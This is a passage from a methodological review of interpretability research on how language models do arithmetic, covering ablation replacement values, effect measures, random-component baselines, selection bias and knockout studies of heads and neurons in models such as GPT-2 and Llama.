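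### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation removes even the part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt, but mean and resample ablation have drawbacks too. The mean may be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resample ablation inserts values that occur on real prompts, but those values encode the numbers from a different problem, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model towards a wrong answer. It also needs many samples, because a single sampled value may be close to the original.

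Mean activations also depend on the prompts used to compute them. Naganna and colleagues use operand pairs that don't appear in the evaluation, and compute a separate mean for each token position, counting back from the end of the prompt. Without this alignment, averaging over prompts of different lengths would mix activations at an operand with activations at an "=".

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, chose zero ablation over mean ablation partly because of a pilot experiment. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from a school mathematics competition. Mean ablation cut the score from about 60 to about 50, whether they applied it to five heads that their analysis linked to reasoning or to five that it linked to the model's state before reasoning training. They concluded that mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. They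 also argued that a suitable average is hard to define for long, varied solutions.

The second argument is reasonable for their task, but the pilot is a poor reason to prefer zeroing. The two groups may matter about equally, and choosing an ablation because it separates them would favour the expected conclusion. In the main experiments on the same benchmark, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, zeroing heads from the earlier state lowered it to 53.0, and zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered it to 0. Trivia heads probably don't do all the mathematics, so general damage is the more plausible explanation. Park and colleagues treat zeroing only as a test of what happens when the heads are switched off completely, and they leave resample ablation to future work.

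The choice of ablation method also affects the scores of finished circuits. Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance on the name task one published circuit keeps when everything else is ablated. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation, and 0.906 with constants tuned to keep the output close to the full model's.

Arithmetic prompts are short and follow fixed templates, so it is fairly easy to find a suitable average activation for mean ablation. Running both mean and resample ablation is practical, with zero ablation as an extra check. If a component matters only when its activations are set to zero, it is more likely that zeroing disrupted the network than that the component contributes to the arithmetic.

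### What counts as an effect

Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does. Huang gave GPT-2 small 200 additions of numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none right, so no ablation could have lowered its score. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, even though the log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83 nats (a probability of about 0.44). An ablation could reduce that probability considerably without changing the accuracy.

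Log-probability can still fall at both extremes, but using it requires a model that can do the task. On the additions, GPT-2 small's log-probability averaged −7.44 nats, which left room for a further drop. But GPT-2 small shows no sign of being able to add, and a component that lowers this figure may only make the model less likely to write a number at all.

Measuring effects by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. On the name task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. After corruption, the right name had a mean probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. To be detected, a harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027. One head known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, but it was detected when they used logit difference.

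Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, such as z₈₆ − z₅₅ for our two additions. It equals log p(86) − log p(55), because the softmax denominator cancels. A component that raises the logits of all number tokens equally leaves the logit difference unchanged but raises the log-probability of 86. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference largely for this reason.

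For arithmetic, logit difference is limited because it covers only two tokens. If an ablation disturbs the units digit and the model now answers 87, the logit gap between 86 and 55 may barely change. Ablation also has no second prompt to supply a wrong answer to compare against. One can use the highest-scoring wrong number instead, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues do when they measure a model's margin, but that number may change from run to run. It is sensible to search with logit difference, report log-probability and accuracy alongside it, and save the model's actual answer.

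Naganna and colleagues score their circuits with a less suitable measure, the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. Logits have no natural zero, so a measure of performance shouldn't change when all of them rise equally. But adding 10 to logits of 9 and 10 raises this ratio from 0.90 to 0.95.

### The relative-probability effect

Stolfo and colleagues introduced a measure of their own, the indirect effect, which several later studies of arithmetic adopted. In the notation of Naganna and colleagues it is

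IE = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the answer to the prompt the model is reading and r′ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the patched activation. P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. Stolfo and colleagues write the same formula with r and r′ exchanged, so a reader who compares papers has to check which answer is which.

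Suppose a patch lowers P(r) from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises P(r′) from 0.01 to 0.3. The first fraction is 0.29/0.01 = 29 and the second is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Half their sum is 16, of which 14.5 comes from the first fraction with its small denominator. The formula also simplifies to

IE = ½ [ P\*(r′)/P(r′) + P(r)/P\*(r) ] − 1

which is the average of two ratios, here 30 and 4, minus 1. The next table keeps everything in the example the same except the starting value of P(r′).

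| P(r′) before the patch | Rise in P(r′) | IE | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.299 | 151 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2999 | 1,501 | 9.4 |

The probabilities after the patch are the same in all three rows, yet the effect grows almost a hundredfold. This makes an average over prompts unstable too. If 99 prompts have an effect of 16 and one has an effect of 1,501, the mean is 31, and nearly half of it comes from that one prompt. The measure also can't fall below −1, so components that oppose the change all fall in the narrow range between −1 and 0.

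When Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-J experiment, they found the same extremely sharp peak as Stolfo and colleagues and traced it to the small denominator. This casts doubt on the peak's height more than its position. In an appendix, Stolfo and colleagues instead added up the changes in the two log-probabilities, which gives the change in logit difference, and the same parts of the network stood out.

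In the control where both prompts have the same result, r and r′ are equal and the formula becomes ½(x + 1/x) − 1, where x is P\*(r)/P(r). Halving the probability and doubling it both give 0.25, so the formula doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. A 10% fall gives less than 0.006, so small effects nearly vanish. This could explain some of the drop from 40.2% to 4.4% in GPT-J, although Stolfo and colleagues report that log-probabilities led to the same conclusions.

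Rankings can amplify the instability. Naganna and colleagues first estimate every neuron's effect with a fast approximation and rank neurons by the mean plus one standard deviation. They intend this to favour large, consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation raises the scores of neurons whose effects vary across prompts. A neuron with an effect of 50 on one prompt and 0 on the other 99 scores about 5.5, while a neuron with an effect of 1 on all 100 prompts scores only 1, even though its mean effect is twice as large. Naganna and colleagues then rerank the top 2,000 neurons in each layer by their average effect under actual patching. This reduces the problem but can't recover a neuron that the first ranking left out.

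### What to record before selection begins

Three ways of changing the prompt, three replacement values and four measures already allow 36 different analyses. A researcher who tries them all and reports the one with the clearest peak will usually find something. She should therefore write down the following before computing any component's effect:

- the model version, the tokenizer, the prompt templates and the range of operands for each operation;
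- which token changes between paired prompts, and how many prompts or pairs the correctness filter removed for each operation;
- which components, layers and positions the search covers, where the hook sits, and the outcome of the tests on it;
- the replacement value, and the prompts from which any average or resampled activation comes;
- the formula for the effect, including which run receives the patch and which answer is r;
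- the intact model's accuracy and log-probability on each operation, to show any floor or ceiling;
- the rule for choosing components, how many it will choose, and which prompts it may use.

Naganna and colleagues search only MLP neurons at the last position from layer 16 onwards, because that is where probes could decode the answer. Their search therefore could not have found a neuron that prepares an operand earlier in the network.

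Naganna and colleagues use 100 prompts per operation and format to select neurons and another 100 to test them. Huang fixed a similar split before measuring any head and saved the random seeds and software versions with the results. Huang then reran each configuration and got identical files except for the time stamp. Huang also committed in advance to a single larger rerun, and so could not discard its less favourable result.

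## Comparing operator-specific effects with random components

Ablating almost any part of a network changes its output a little, so an effect of 0.4 nats is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers can compare it with the effects of ablating many randomly drawn sets of components, each the same size as the candidate set. To claim that an effect is specific to addition, they also have to compare addition with another operation, for both the candidate and random sets.

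### From a ranking to a p-value

Suppose a researcher is looking for five attention heads that matter for addition. She can select and test them in five steps:

1. Before measuring anything, split the prompts at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, measure the effect of every head and select the five with the largest effects.
3. On the second half, the held-out prompts, measure the effect of those five.
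4. Draw at least 1,000 random sets of five heads and measure each set on the same held-out prompts.
5. Count the random sets whose effect is at least as large as the candidates'. If k of B sets qualify, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

This is a Monte Carlo p-value. If the candidates were no different from a random draw, they would be one of B + 1 interchangeable sets, and p is the share of those sets that do at least as well as the candidates. The added 1s count the candidates themselves. Without them, p is zero whenever no random set reaches the candidates' effect, but a count of all possible sets could never give zero because it would include the candidates. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages omit the 1s, which understates p by about 1/B and often raises the false positive rate. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that,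 in permutation tests, the formula is exact if all draws are distinct and none repeats the original. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 481 million sets of five, so repeats are rare.

The number of draws limits how small p can get. With 1,000 draws, the minimum is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. One experiment in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the average of three random controls, and with three draws p could not fall below 0.25. More draws also make the estimate of p more precise. If the true value is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.022 with 100 draws and about 0.007 with 1,000.

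Huang measured each head once and took a set's effect to be the average of its five heads' separate effects, so drawing 1,000 sets takes no extra runs. But this average can miss the effect of heads that back each other up, since each may have almost no effect alone even when their combined effect is large. A claim about what five heads do together requires ablating all five at once, in the random sets too. For 1,000 sets and two operations, that means about 2,000 batched runs, which is practical with short arithmetic prompts and a small model.

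### Why the selection prompts can't be reused

Suppose that none of a network's 144 heads affects addition, and that each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest-ranked heads will still have an average effect of about 0.11 nats on the prompts used to rank them, because the ranking selects the heads with the largest positive errors. On fresh prompts, their average will be close to zero. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that evaluating the selected analysis on independent data keeps the random fluctuations that influenced the selection out of the final result. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that inflation was greatest when samples were small, measurements were noisy and candidates were nearly tied. Near-ties are common in a search over components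 because most components have effects close to zero.

Adding a random baseline does not help if it uses the same prompts that were used to select the heads. On those prompts, the five heads with the largest effects have a higher average effect than any other five. No random set can have a higher average, so p comes out at 0.001 even in a network where no head matters. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, uses the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data, and traces warnings about it back to the 1940s.

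Reusing the selection prompts for measurement is especially harmful when comparing operations. If the researcher selects heads on addition prompts, reports their effect on those same prompts and then measures subtraction on fresh ones, only the addition figure is inflated. In the imaginary network above, the heads would appear to affect addition by 0.11 nats more than subtraction.

The two halves must also not share equivalent problems. A random split can put "34+52=" in one half and "52+34=" in the other, so it is safer to remove duplicates and keep such pairs in the same half. This matters most for division and for small operand ranges, which have few distinct problems.

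Splitting the data matters more when effects are small. Huang's rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the copying prompts correlated at 0.974, so luck played little part in selecting the top five. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a preprint on whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer, reports a weaker and less stable effect. One intervention on Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, with a 95% interval of 0.0003 to 0.0035. On the test data the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

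### Testing many components or operators

Researchers often want a p-value for every head rather than for one set of heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and ranking them against each other always gives exactly 51 of them a p-value below 0.05, whether or not any head performs addition. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00005. But each head has only 1,023 others to compare with, so its p-value can't fall below 1/1,024, and no head can pass. Comparing heads with each other can therefore rank them but can't establish that each one is exceptional. Testing one set, selected beforehand on separate prompts, avoids this problem.

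Comparing operations adds tests, because four operations form six pairs. The Holm procedure corrects for this and is less conservative than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied it to eight tests, each of which compared a direction or subspace with 500 random ones from the same layer. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.002, and all the corrected values were 0.02 or lower. With only 100 draws per test, the smallest possible corrected value would have been about 0.08, so no test could have passed at the 0.05 level.

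The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may be more suitable for an exploratory search. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, whereas Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used it across 18 combinations of model and intervention. Whichever correction researchers use, they have to count every comparison they ran, including any they left out of the paper.

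### Random sets that resemble the candidates

Components drawn uniformly at random are an easy control to beat because most components do little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that a search had selected on school word problems lowered the arithmetic score by 60.2%. Zeroing five random heads changed it by 0.93%, with a standard deviation of 3.90. This rules out that removing any five heads would do as much harm, but not that the model needs the chosen five for all kinds of text rather than for arithmetic in particular.

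A random set of neurons can do more damage than a random set of heads. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that corrupting selected "reasoning neurons" in Llama2-7B reduced performance on word problems of the same kind by 12.29%, while corrupting the same number of random neurons reduced it by 5.47%, almost half as much. A matched random baseline makes the comparison fairer by drawing sets that share other properties with the candidates.

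Layer is the easiest property to match. Later layers build on the early ones, so damage to early layers tends to spread. When *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed random layers from a small Qwen model, the harm varied widely because some draws included critical early layers. Four of Huang's five copying heads are in the first two layers of GPT-2 small, so Huang also drew random sets with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. Each set had five different heads, none of them candidates. Matching on layer makes the comparison more relevant, but not always stricter. In GPT-2 small, it raised the average effect of a random set from 0.029 to 0.051 nats but lowered the 95th percentile from 0.113 to 0.098. In DistilGPT2, the average also fell, from 0.080 to 0.054.

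Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, adds an upper bound to the layer-matched control by ablating every head in the candidates' layers. If ablating a few candidates hurts performance nearly as much as ablating all the heads, the other heads in those layers probably contribute little. In a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20. Ablating four random heads from the same layer left accuracy unchanged.

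The kind of component matters because a whole MLP layer is much larger than a single head. Li and Subramani (2026) report in the preprint *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that MLPs make up about 4% of the components of Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. All six of their task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. A uniform draw of 17 components would contain fewer than one MLP on average, so they matched their random sets on the number of MLPs and heads.

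This is a problem for claims about arithmetic, which often concern one MLP. The layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B is the only MLP in its layer, and comparing it with the model's other 31 MLPs, which are all at different depths, can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. The 28 neurons within that MLP that Feucht and colleagues singled out are easier to test, because the same layer has thousands of other neurons to draw from.

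One can also match the size of the activation that the ablation removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, has learned to pick out. The study adds features to a random set in random order until

| ‖r‖ − ‖s‖ | ≤ τ‖s‖

where s is the vector that the candidate features contribute to the residual stream, r is the random set's contribution, and τ is the tolerance.

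The result can depend on which norm is used to match the random components. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), one head of Gemma 4 31B had 2.8 times the effect of heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times the effect of heads with similar output-projection norms. Most of the difference in the first comparison may therefore come from how strongly the head's output projection writes to the residual stream. It is better to match components by the size of their contribution to the stream, as the feature study does, than by the size of their activation before the projection.

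General importance is the hardest property to match. The researcher measures it by ablating each component on text unrelated to the task, such as news paragraphs without numbers, and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. She then groups components into bands of similar damage and draws each replacement from the candidate's band. If the text contained sums, a component that really adds would score as generally important, its matched controls might also be components that add, and it could fail the test for that reason. Each additional property also leaves fewer components to draw from. Matching 144 heads on both layer and importance may leave only one or two replacements for each candidate.

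Eftekharizadeh calls for controls matched on layer, kind and general importance, but the experiment matched only layer and kind. Models read that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, answered multiple-choice questions, and then explained their answers. The experiment tested whether a few components carried the hint's effect on the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top-ranked components had 2.42 times the effect of a matched random set. Eftekharizadeh also required the top components' effect on an independent subset to be at least twice the random set's effect and at least twice its own spread. It was 1.85 times the random set's effect and 0.57 times its own spread, so the claim failed.

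The 1.85 alone would narrowly miss a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The 0.57 is a more serious problem, because components can't be ranked reliably using an effect smaller than its own spread. The procedure had worked on a larger effect earlier in development, when 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a different hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the data don't establish where the effect on the explanation is located.

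### Six published circuits against random circuits

The choice of random sets can change the verdict on a published circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits, each consisting of edges between components. Two of them come from Tracr, a program that compiles written instructions into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in it. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

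- the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text;
- the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
- the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

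The greater-than circuit is the closest to arithmetic, since it has to compare two numbers.

Three of Shi and colleagues' tests check whether a circuit meets an ideal standard. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outscores the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test knocks out the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's across prompts. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of the removals of added edges. The test uses a Bonferroni correction across edges.

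Their other two tests use 100 random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reaches a given size. In the sufficiency test, the candidate circuit alone must reproduce the model's scores more closely than at least 90% of the random circuits. In the partial necessity test, knocking out the candidate must do more harm than knocking out at least 90% of the random circuits. They ran this test once with random circuits drawn from outside the candidate and once with circuits drawn from the whole model.

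| Test | Both Tracr circuits | Induction | Name | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | reports conflict |
| Sufficiency: beats random circuits with this share of the model | not reported | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, draws from outside the circuit | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
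| Partial necessity, draws from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The four discovered circuits are clearly better than random ones, but none meets every ideal. The induction circuit outscored the full model on only 3% of inputs, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the name circuit on 24%. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the name circuit's with little loss. They report in the main text that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but in an appendix they say that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from the irrelevant ones.

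Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no deviation from the ideal, and deviations are easier to miss in small datasets. The induction data consist of 40 stretches of text, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real deviation. They report a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit in the independence test because their procedure divides the count by the number of permutations without adding 1. Adding 1 probably wouldn't change the verdict.

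The docstring circuit shows why the source of the random sets matters. Knocking it out does more harm than knocking out equally large circuits drawn from the rest of the model, but not reliably more than knocking out circuits drawn from the whole model, which can include some of the docstring circuit's own edges. Huang's uniform draws have less of this overlap, but about 16% of random sets of five heads still contain at least one candidate. Excluding the candidates from the draws tests whether they matter more than the other heads.

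Shi and colleagues also found that replacing every activation in GPT-2 small with its value from a corrupted prompt did less harm than replacing only those in the name circuit or the greater-than circuit. The pattern disappeared when they used zero ablation instead. They conclude that the size of a knockout effect is not enough to judge a circuit.

At the 0.05 level with 100 draws, their rule and the p-value above both require the candidate to beat at least 96 random circuits. With 1,000 draws, their rule would require it to beat about 916, because it only has to be convincingly better than 90% of them, while p = (k + 1)/(B + 1) would require 951. A paper should therefore say which rule it used.

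### The operator-specific contrast

A set of components can pass all these comparisons on addition and still matter just as much for subtraction. The operator-specific contrast measures the difference:

contrast(S) = effect of S on addition − effect of S on subtraction

The following numbers are invented. Ablating five candidate heads raises the loss by 0.90 nats on held-out additions and 0.60 nats on held-out subtractions, so the contrast is 0.30. The researcher computes the same contrast for 1,000 uniform random sets of heads and for 1,000 sets matched on general importance. Of the uniform sets, 12 reach 0.30, which gives p = 13/1,001 = 0.013. Of the matched sets, 140 reach 0.30, which gives p = 141/1,001 = 0.141. The evidence that ablating the candidate heads specifically harms addition is therefore much weaker when the comparison accounts for general importance.

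The two baselines can disagree because larger effects leave room for larger differences. Suppose that every component in this model has one and a half times as large an effect on the loss for addition as for subtraction, perhaps because the model's initial predictions are more confident on addition. A minor head's effects might then be 0.06 and 0.04 nats, a contrast of 0.02, while the candidates' contrast would be 0.30 only because their effects are larger. Uniform draws consist mostly of minor heads and rarely reach 0.30, whereas matched draws often do. The matched result means that contrasts of this size are fairly common among heads of similar importance, so this one is weak evidence of a role particular to addition, though the result doesn't prove that the candidates treat the two operations alike.

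The researcher should measure the effects on both addition and subtraction for each random set, then take the difference as that set's contrast. Separate tests that give a p-value of 0.03 for one operation and 0.08 for the other do not show that the effects differ, since nearly equal effects could produce both results. If she did not predict which operation the heads would favour, she should count every random set whose contrast is at least 0.30 in either direction.

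If the researcher selected the heads for their contrast, she can also check the result by scrambling the labels. Eftekharizadeh did this with a direction in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B that had been fitted to the misleading hint. Removing the direction had a larger effect than removing random directions that matched the general shape of the activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said. For arithmetic, the researcher would shuffle the labels "addition" and "subtraction" on the selection prompts, rerun the whole search and measure the contrast of the heads it selects. Repeating this many times shows how large a contrast the search produces when the labels are unrelated to the operations.

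Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, one result met the standard set in advance, but the edit along the tested direction was roughly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. The larger edit could account for the larger effect. An operator contrast has the same weakness if the replacement values lie further from the normal activations on addition prompts than on subtraction prompts, so the size of the change is worth reporting for each operation.

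### Copying and addition in GPT-2

Huang's study is the most complete published example of the procedure, although it targeted copying and used arithmetic only as the comparison. The five selected heads had a held-out effect of 0.412 nats on copying. Resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474, which reflects uncertainty about the prompts but not about the choice of heads. None of the 1,000 uniform random sets and none of the layer-matched sets reached 0.412, so p was 0.001 in both comparisons.

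Ablating the heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying, so the contrast between copying and addition was only 0.139 nats. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a contrast at least as large, which gives p = 0.078. In the larger rerun, with 500 examples per task, the contrast shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Ablating the heads still had a larger effect on copying than ablating random sets, again with p = 0.001.

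The middle 90% of the random sets' contrasts ran from −0.130 to 0.163 nats, about twice as wide as the range for their effects on copying alone (−0.033 to 0.113 nats). Much of this spread may come from real differences in how heads affect the two tasks, which more prompts or random draws would not remove. A contrast therefore usually has to be larger than a single-task effect to stand out from the random sets.

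The result was different for DistilGPT2, whose five selected heads had an effect of 0.586 nats on copying and a contrast of 0.492, which no random set matched (p = 0.001). But Huang compared contrasts only with uniform random sets, which is the easier test. Neither model answered any addition problem correctly, so the comparison shows whether the heads matter more for copying than for the probability of an answer the models can't work out. It provides no evidence about heads that do arithmetic.

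### Random baselines in studies of arithmetic

No published study of arithmetic appears to have compared an operator-specific contrast with the same contrast for random or matched components. Several studies include random controls for one operation at a time. For example, Naganna and colleagues found that their shared neurons outperformed random sets of the same size for every operation, but this doesn't test whether a set of neurons favours one operation over another. The closest result to a null comes from a pilot on competition mathematics, in which mean ablation barely separated the two groups of heads that Park and colleagues compared, but neither group was random.

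Li and Subramani come closest to running this test. They extracted circuits for addition and five other tasks in five models, using 1,000 examples per task, and measured the effect of each ablation on 200 held-out examples. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five circuits. This comparison is demanding because the same search selected all six circuits, and each contains components that matter for some task.

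For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than other tasks' circuits under one search method and 5.4 points more under another. For circuits made of single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. An addition circuit of heads and MLPs can therefore do more damage than random sets of components and still be no more important for addition than a circuit found for an unrelated task.

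When Li and Subramani ablated only the components unique to the addition circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five circuits, ablating the unique components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. These results are good evidence that some heads and MLPs matter more for addition than for choosing a name or answering a science question. They can't show that these components matter more for addition than for subtraction, because none of the other five tasks, which include Boolean logic, is arithmetic. Ablating a component that brings two numbers together for any arithmetic operation, or one that makes number tokens more likely, would produce the same result.

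## Removing the component: tests of necessity

In a knockout test, a researcher ablates only the candidate component and checks how much arithmetic the model can still do. The component can be a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a subspace, which is a set of directions in the residual stream. To remove a subspace, she overwrites only the part of the state that lies along those directions.

Removing a component supports the claim that it is necessary if this reduces performance on held-out sums more than removing matched random components does. The drop should also appear with more than one replacement value, and the model should still handle ordinary text. A small drop is only weak evidence against necessity, because other components may have compensated for the missing one. To argue that the model doesn't need a component, a researcher has to show that removing it makes no difference even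 when its likely backups are also removed. Shi and colleagues' independence test sets a stricter standard for necessity.

### A few heads in Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, removed each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-7B, one at a time, by setting its parameters to zero. They tested the model after each removal on the same 1,600 prompts, which covered four operations on two-digit numbers. The intact model answered 74.8% correctly. Removing a head lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points or less for 976 of the heads, and by more than 10 for only three. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after removing each of those three.

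| Operation | Intact model | Without head 22 of layer 17 | Without head 9 of layer 15 | Without head 19 of layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 |

Yu and Ananiadou didn't compare against random heads, but they didn't need to because they tested every head in the model. They chose the heads and measured their effects on the same prompts, which would matter for small effects but can't explain a loss of 54 points on addition. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because the head that matters most for addition hardly affects division, and vice versa. The effect on subtraction is less certain, because the table implies that removing head 22 of layer 17 lowered accuracy by 23% of its original value, but elsewhere the paper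 gives 52.6% for the same head on two-digit subtraction.

No head was nearly as important for multiplication. Removing the most important one lowered two-digit accuracy by 11.2%. Multiplication may depend on many heads that each contribute a little, or on heads that back each other up, and removing one head at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the heads store memorized one-digit facts such as 5+2=7. They argue that removal did similar damage to problems with one, two and three digits, and to steps with and without a carry. For addition, accuracy fell by 59.2% on steps that need only a memorized fact and by 57.1% on steps that need a carry, but the figures for subtraction were further apart, at 49.8% and 65.5%. Matching losses would also result from removing a head that only moved an operand to the last position. The knockout therefore shows that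 Llama-7B relies on the head for addition, but gives little reason to think that the sums are stored there.

### The neurons behind the heads

Yu and Ananiadou investigated what the head for addition does by comparing neurons in the intact model with the same neurons after removing the head. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the answer, then ranked neurons by how far this score fell. On "3+5=", the neurons whose scores fell most promote tokens such as "8", "eight" and "VIII".

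They then returned to the intact model and zeroed the top-ranked neurons for each one-digit addition and subtraction problem. Removing ten neurons lowered accuracy by 68.4%, removing 30 lowered it by 89.5%, and removing 99 lowered it by 100%. They don't report a control that zeroes the same number of random neurons, but another result largely makes up for this. Zeroing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, about 165,000 of them, lowered accuracy by only 3.9%. Zeroing a random 99 of those would probably lower it even less.

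A more serious flaw is that the neurons were selected separately for each problem and tested on that same problem. Removing the neurons that most promote "8" on "3+5=" is almost certain to stop the model from answering 8. A better test would select neurons on "3+5=" and remove them on "2+6=", which has the same answer. Even this test would not show whether the neurons do the addition or only output a sum already computed.

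One study chose neurons in earlier layers (0 to 15) without looking at individual problems. It selected neurons whose outputs, once passed through an attention layer, point towards words for numbers or operations. Zeroing 1,953 such neurons lowered accuracy by 53.9%, against 2.6% for the same number of random neurons from the same layers. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't show that they matter for arithmetic in particular, because a model may need the same neurons to read any text that contains numbers.

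### Necessary components that don't show the answer

The preprint *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* includes knockouts that its researchers ran by hand to grade language models' explanations. They studied ten components of Llama-3-8B from the circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found for sums of three numbers, A+B+C. The intact model answers all 99 test prompts correctly, so accuracy started at 1.000.

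Three heads bring the operands to the last position. Zeroing the head that attends to A reduced accuracy to 0.192, zeroing the head for B reduced it to 0.374, and zeroing the main head for C reduced it to 0.747. Zeroing the layer-20 MLP reduced accuracy to 0.737. By Barez and colleagues' formula, the necessity score is 0.81 for the head that carries A but 0.26 for this MLP, since the model gets 73 of the 99 sums right without the MLP.

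The layer-20 MLP would be easy to overlook with the logit lens, because the correct answer is among the top five tokens in its output on only 5% of prompts. The layer-29 MLP looks much more like a source of the answer, with the correct token in its top five on 39% of prompts, yet zeroing it left accuracy at 1.000. For the layer-31 MLP the share was 57%, and zeroing it reduced accuracy only to 0.990. Its output also gave nearly equal scores to the operands and to partial sums such as A+B, so it seems to promote numbers in general. Removing a layer-26 head that pointed to the answer left accuracy at 1.000, as did removing the layer-28 head described earlier.

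These annotations include no random components. The two late MLPs provide a rough comparison, because they show that zeroing an MLP in the upper part of the model doesn't always break addition. But they were chosen for a different reason, so they can't replace a random baseline.

### Removing subspaces layer by layer

A subspace knockout can leave most of a layer's information in place. In their preprint, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, replace part of the state h at the "=" position as follows:

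h ← h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average state over problems that the model answers correctly, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For example, if the subspace is one-dimensional and the coordinate along it is 7 for h and 4 for h̄, the intervention changes h's coordinate to 4 and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

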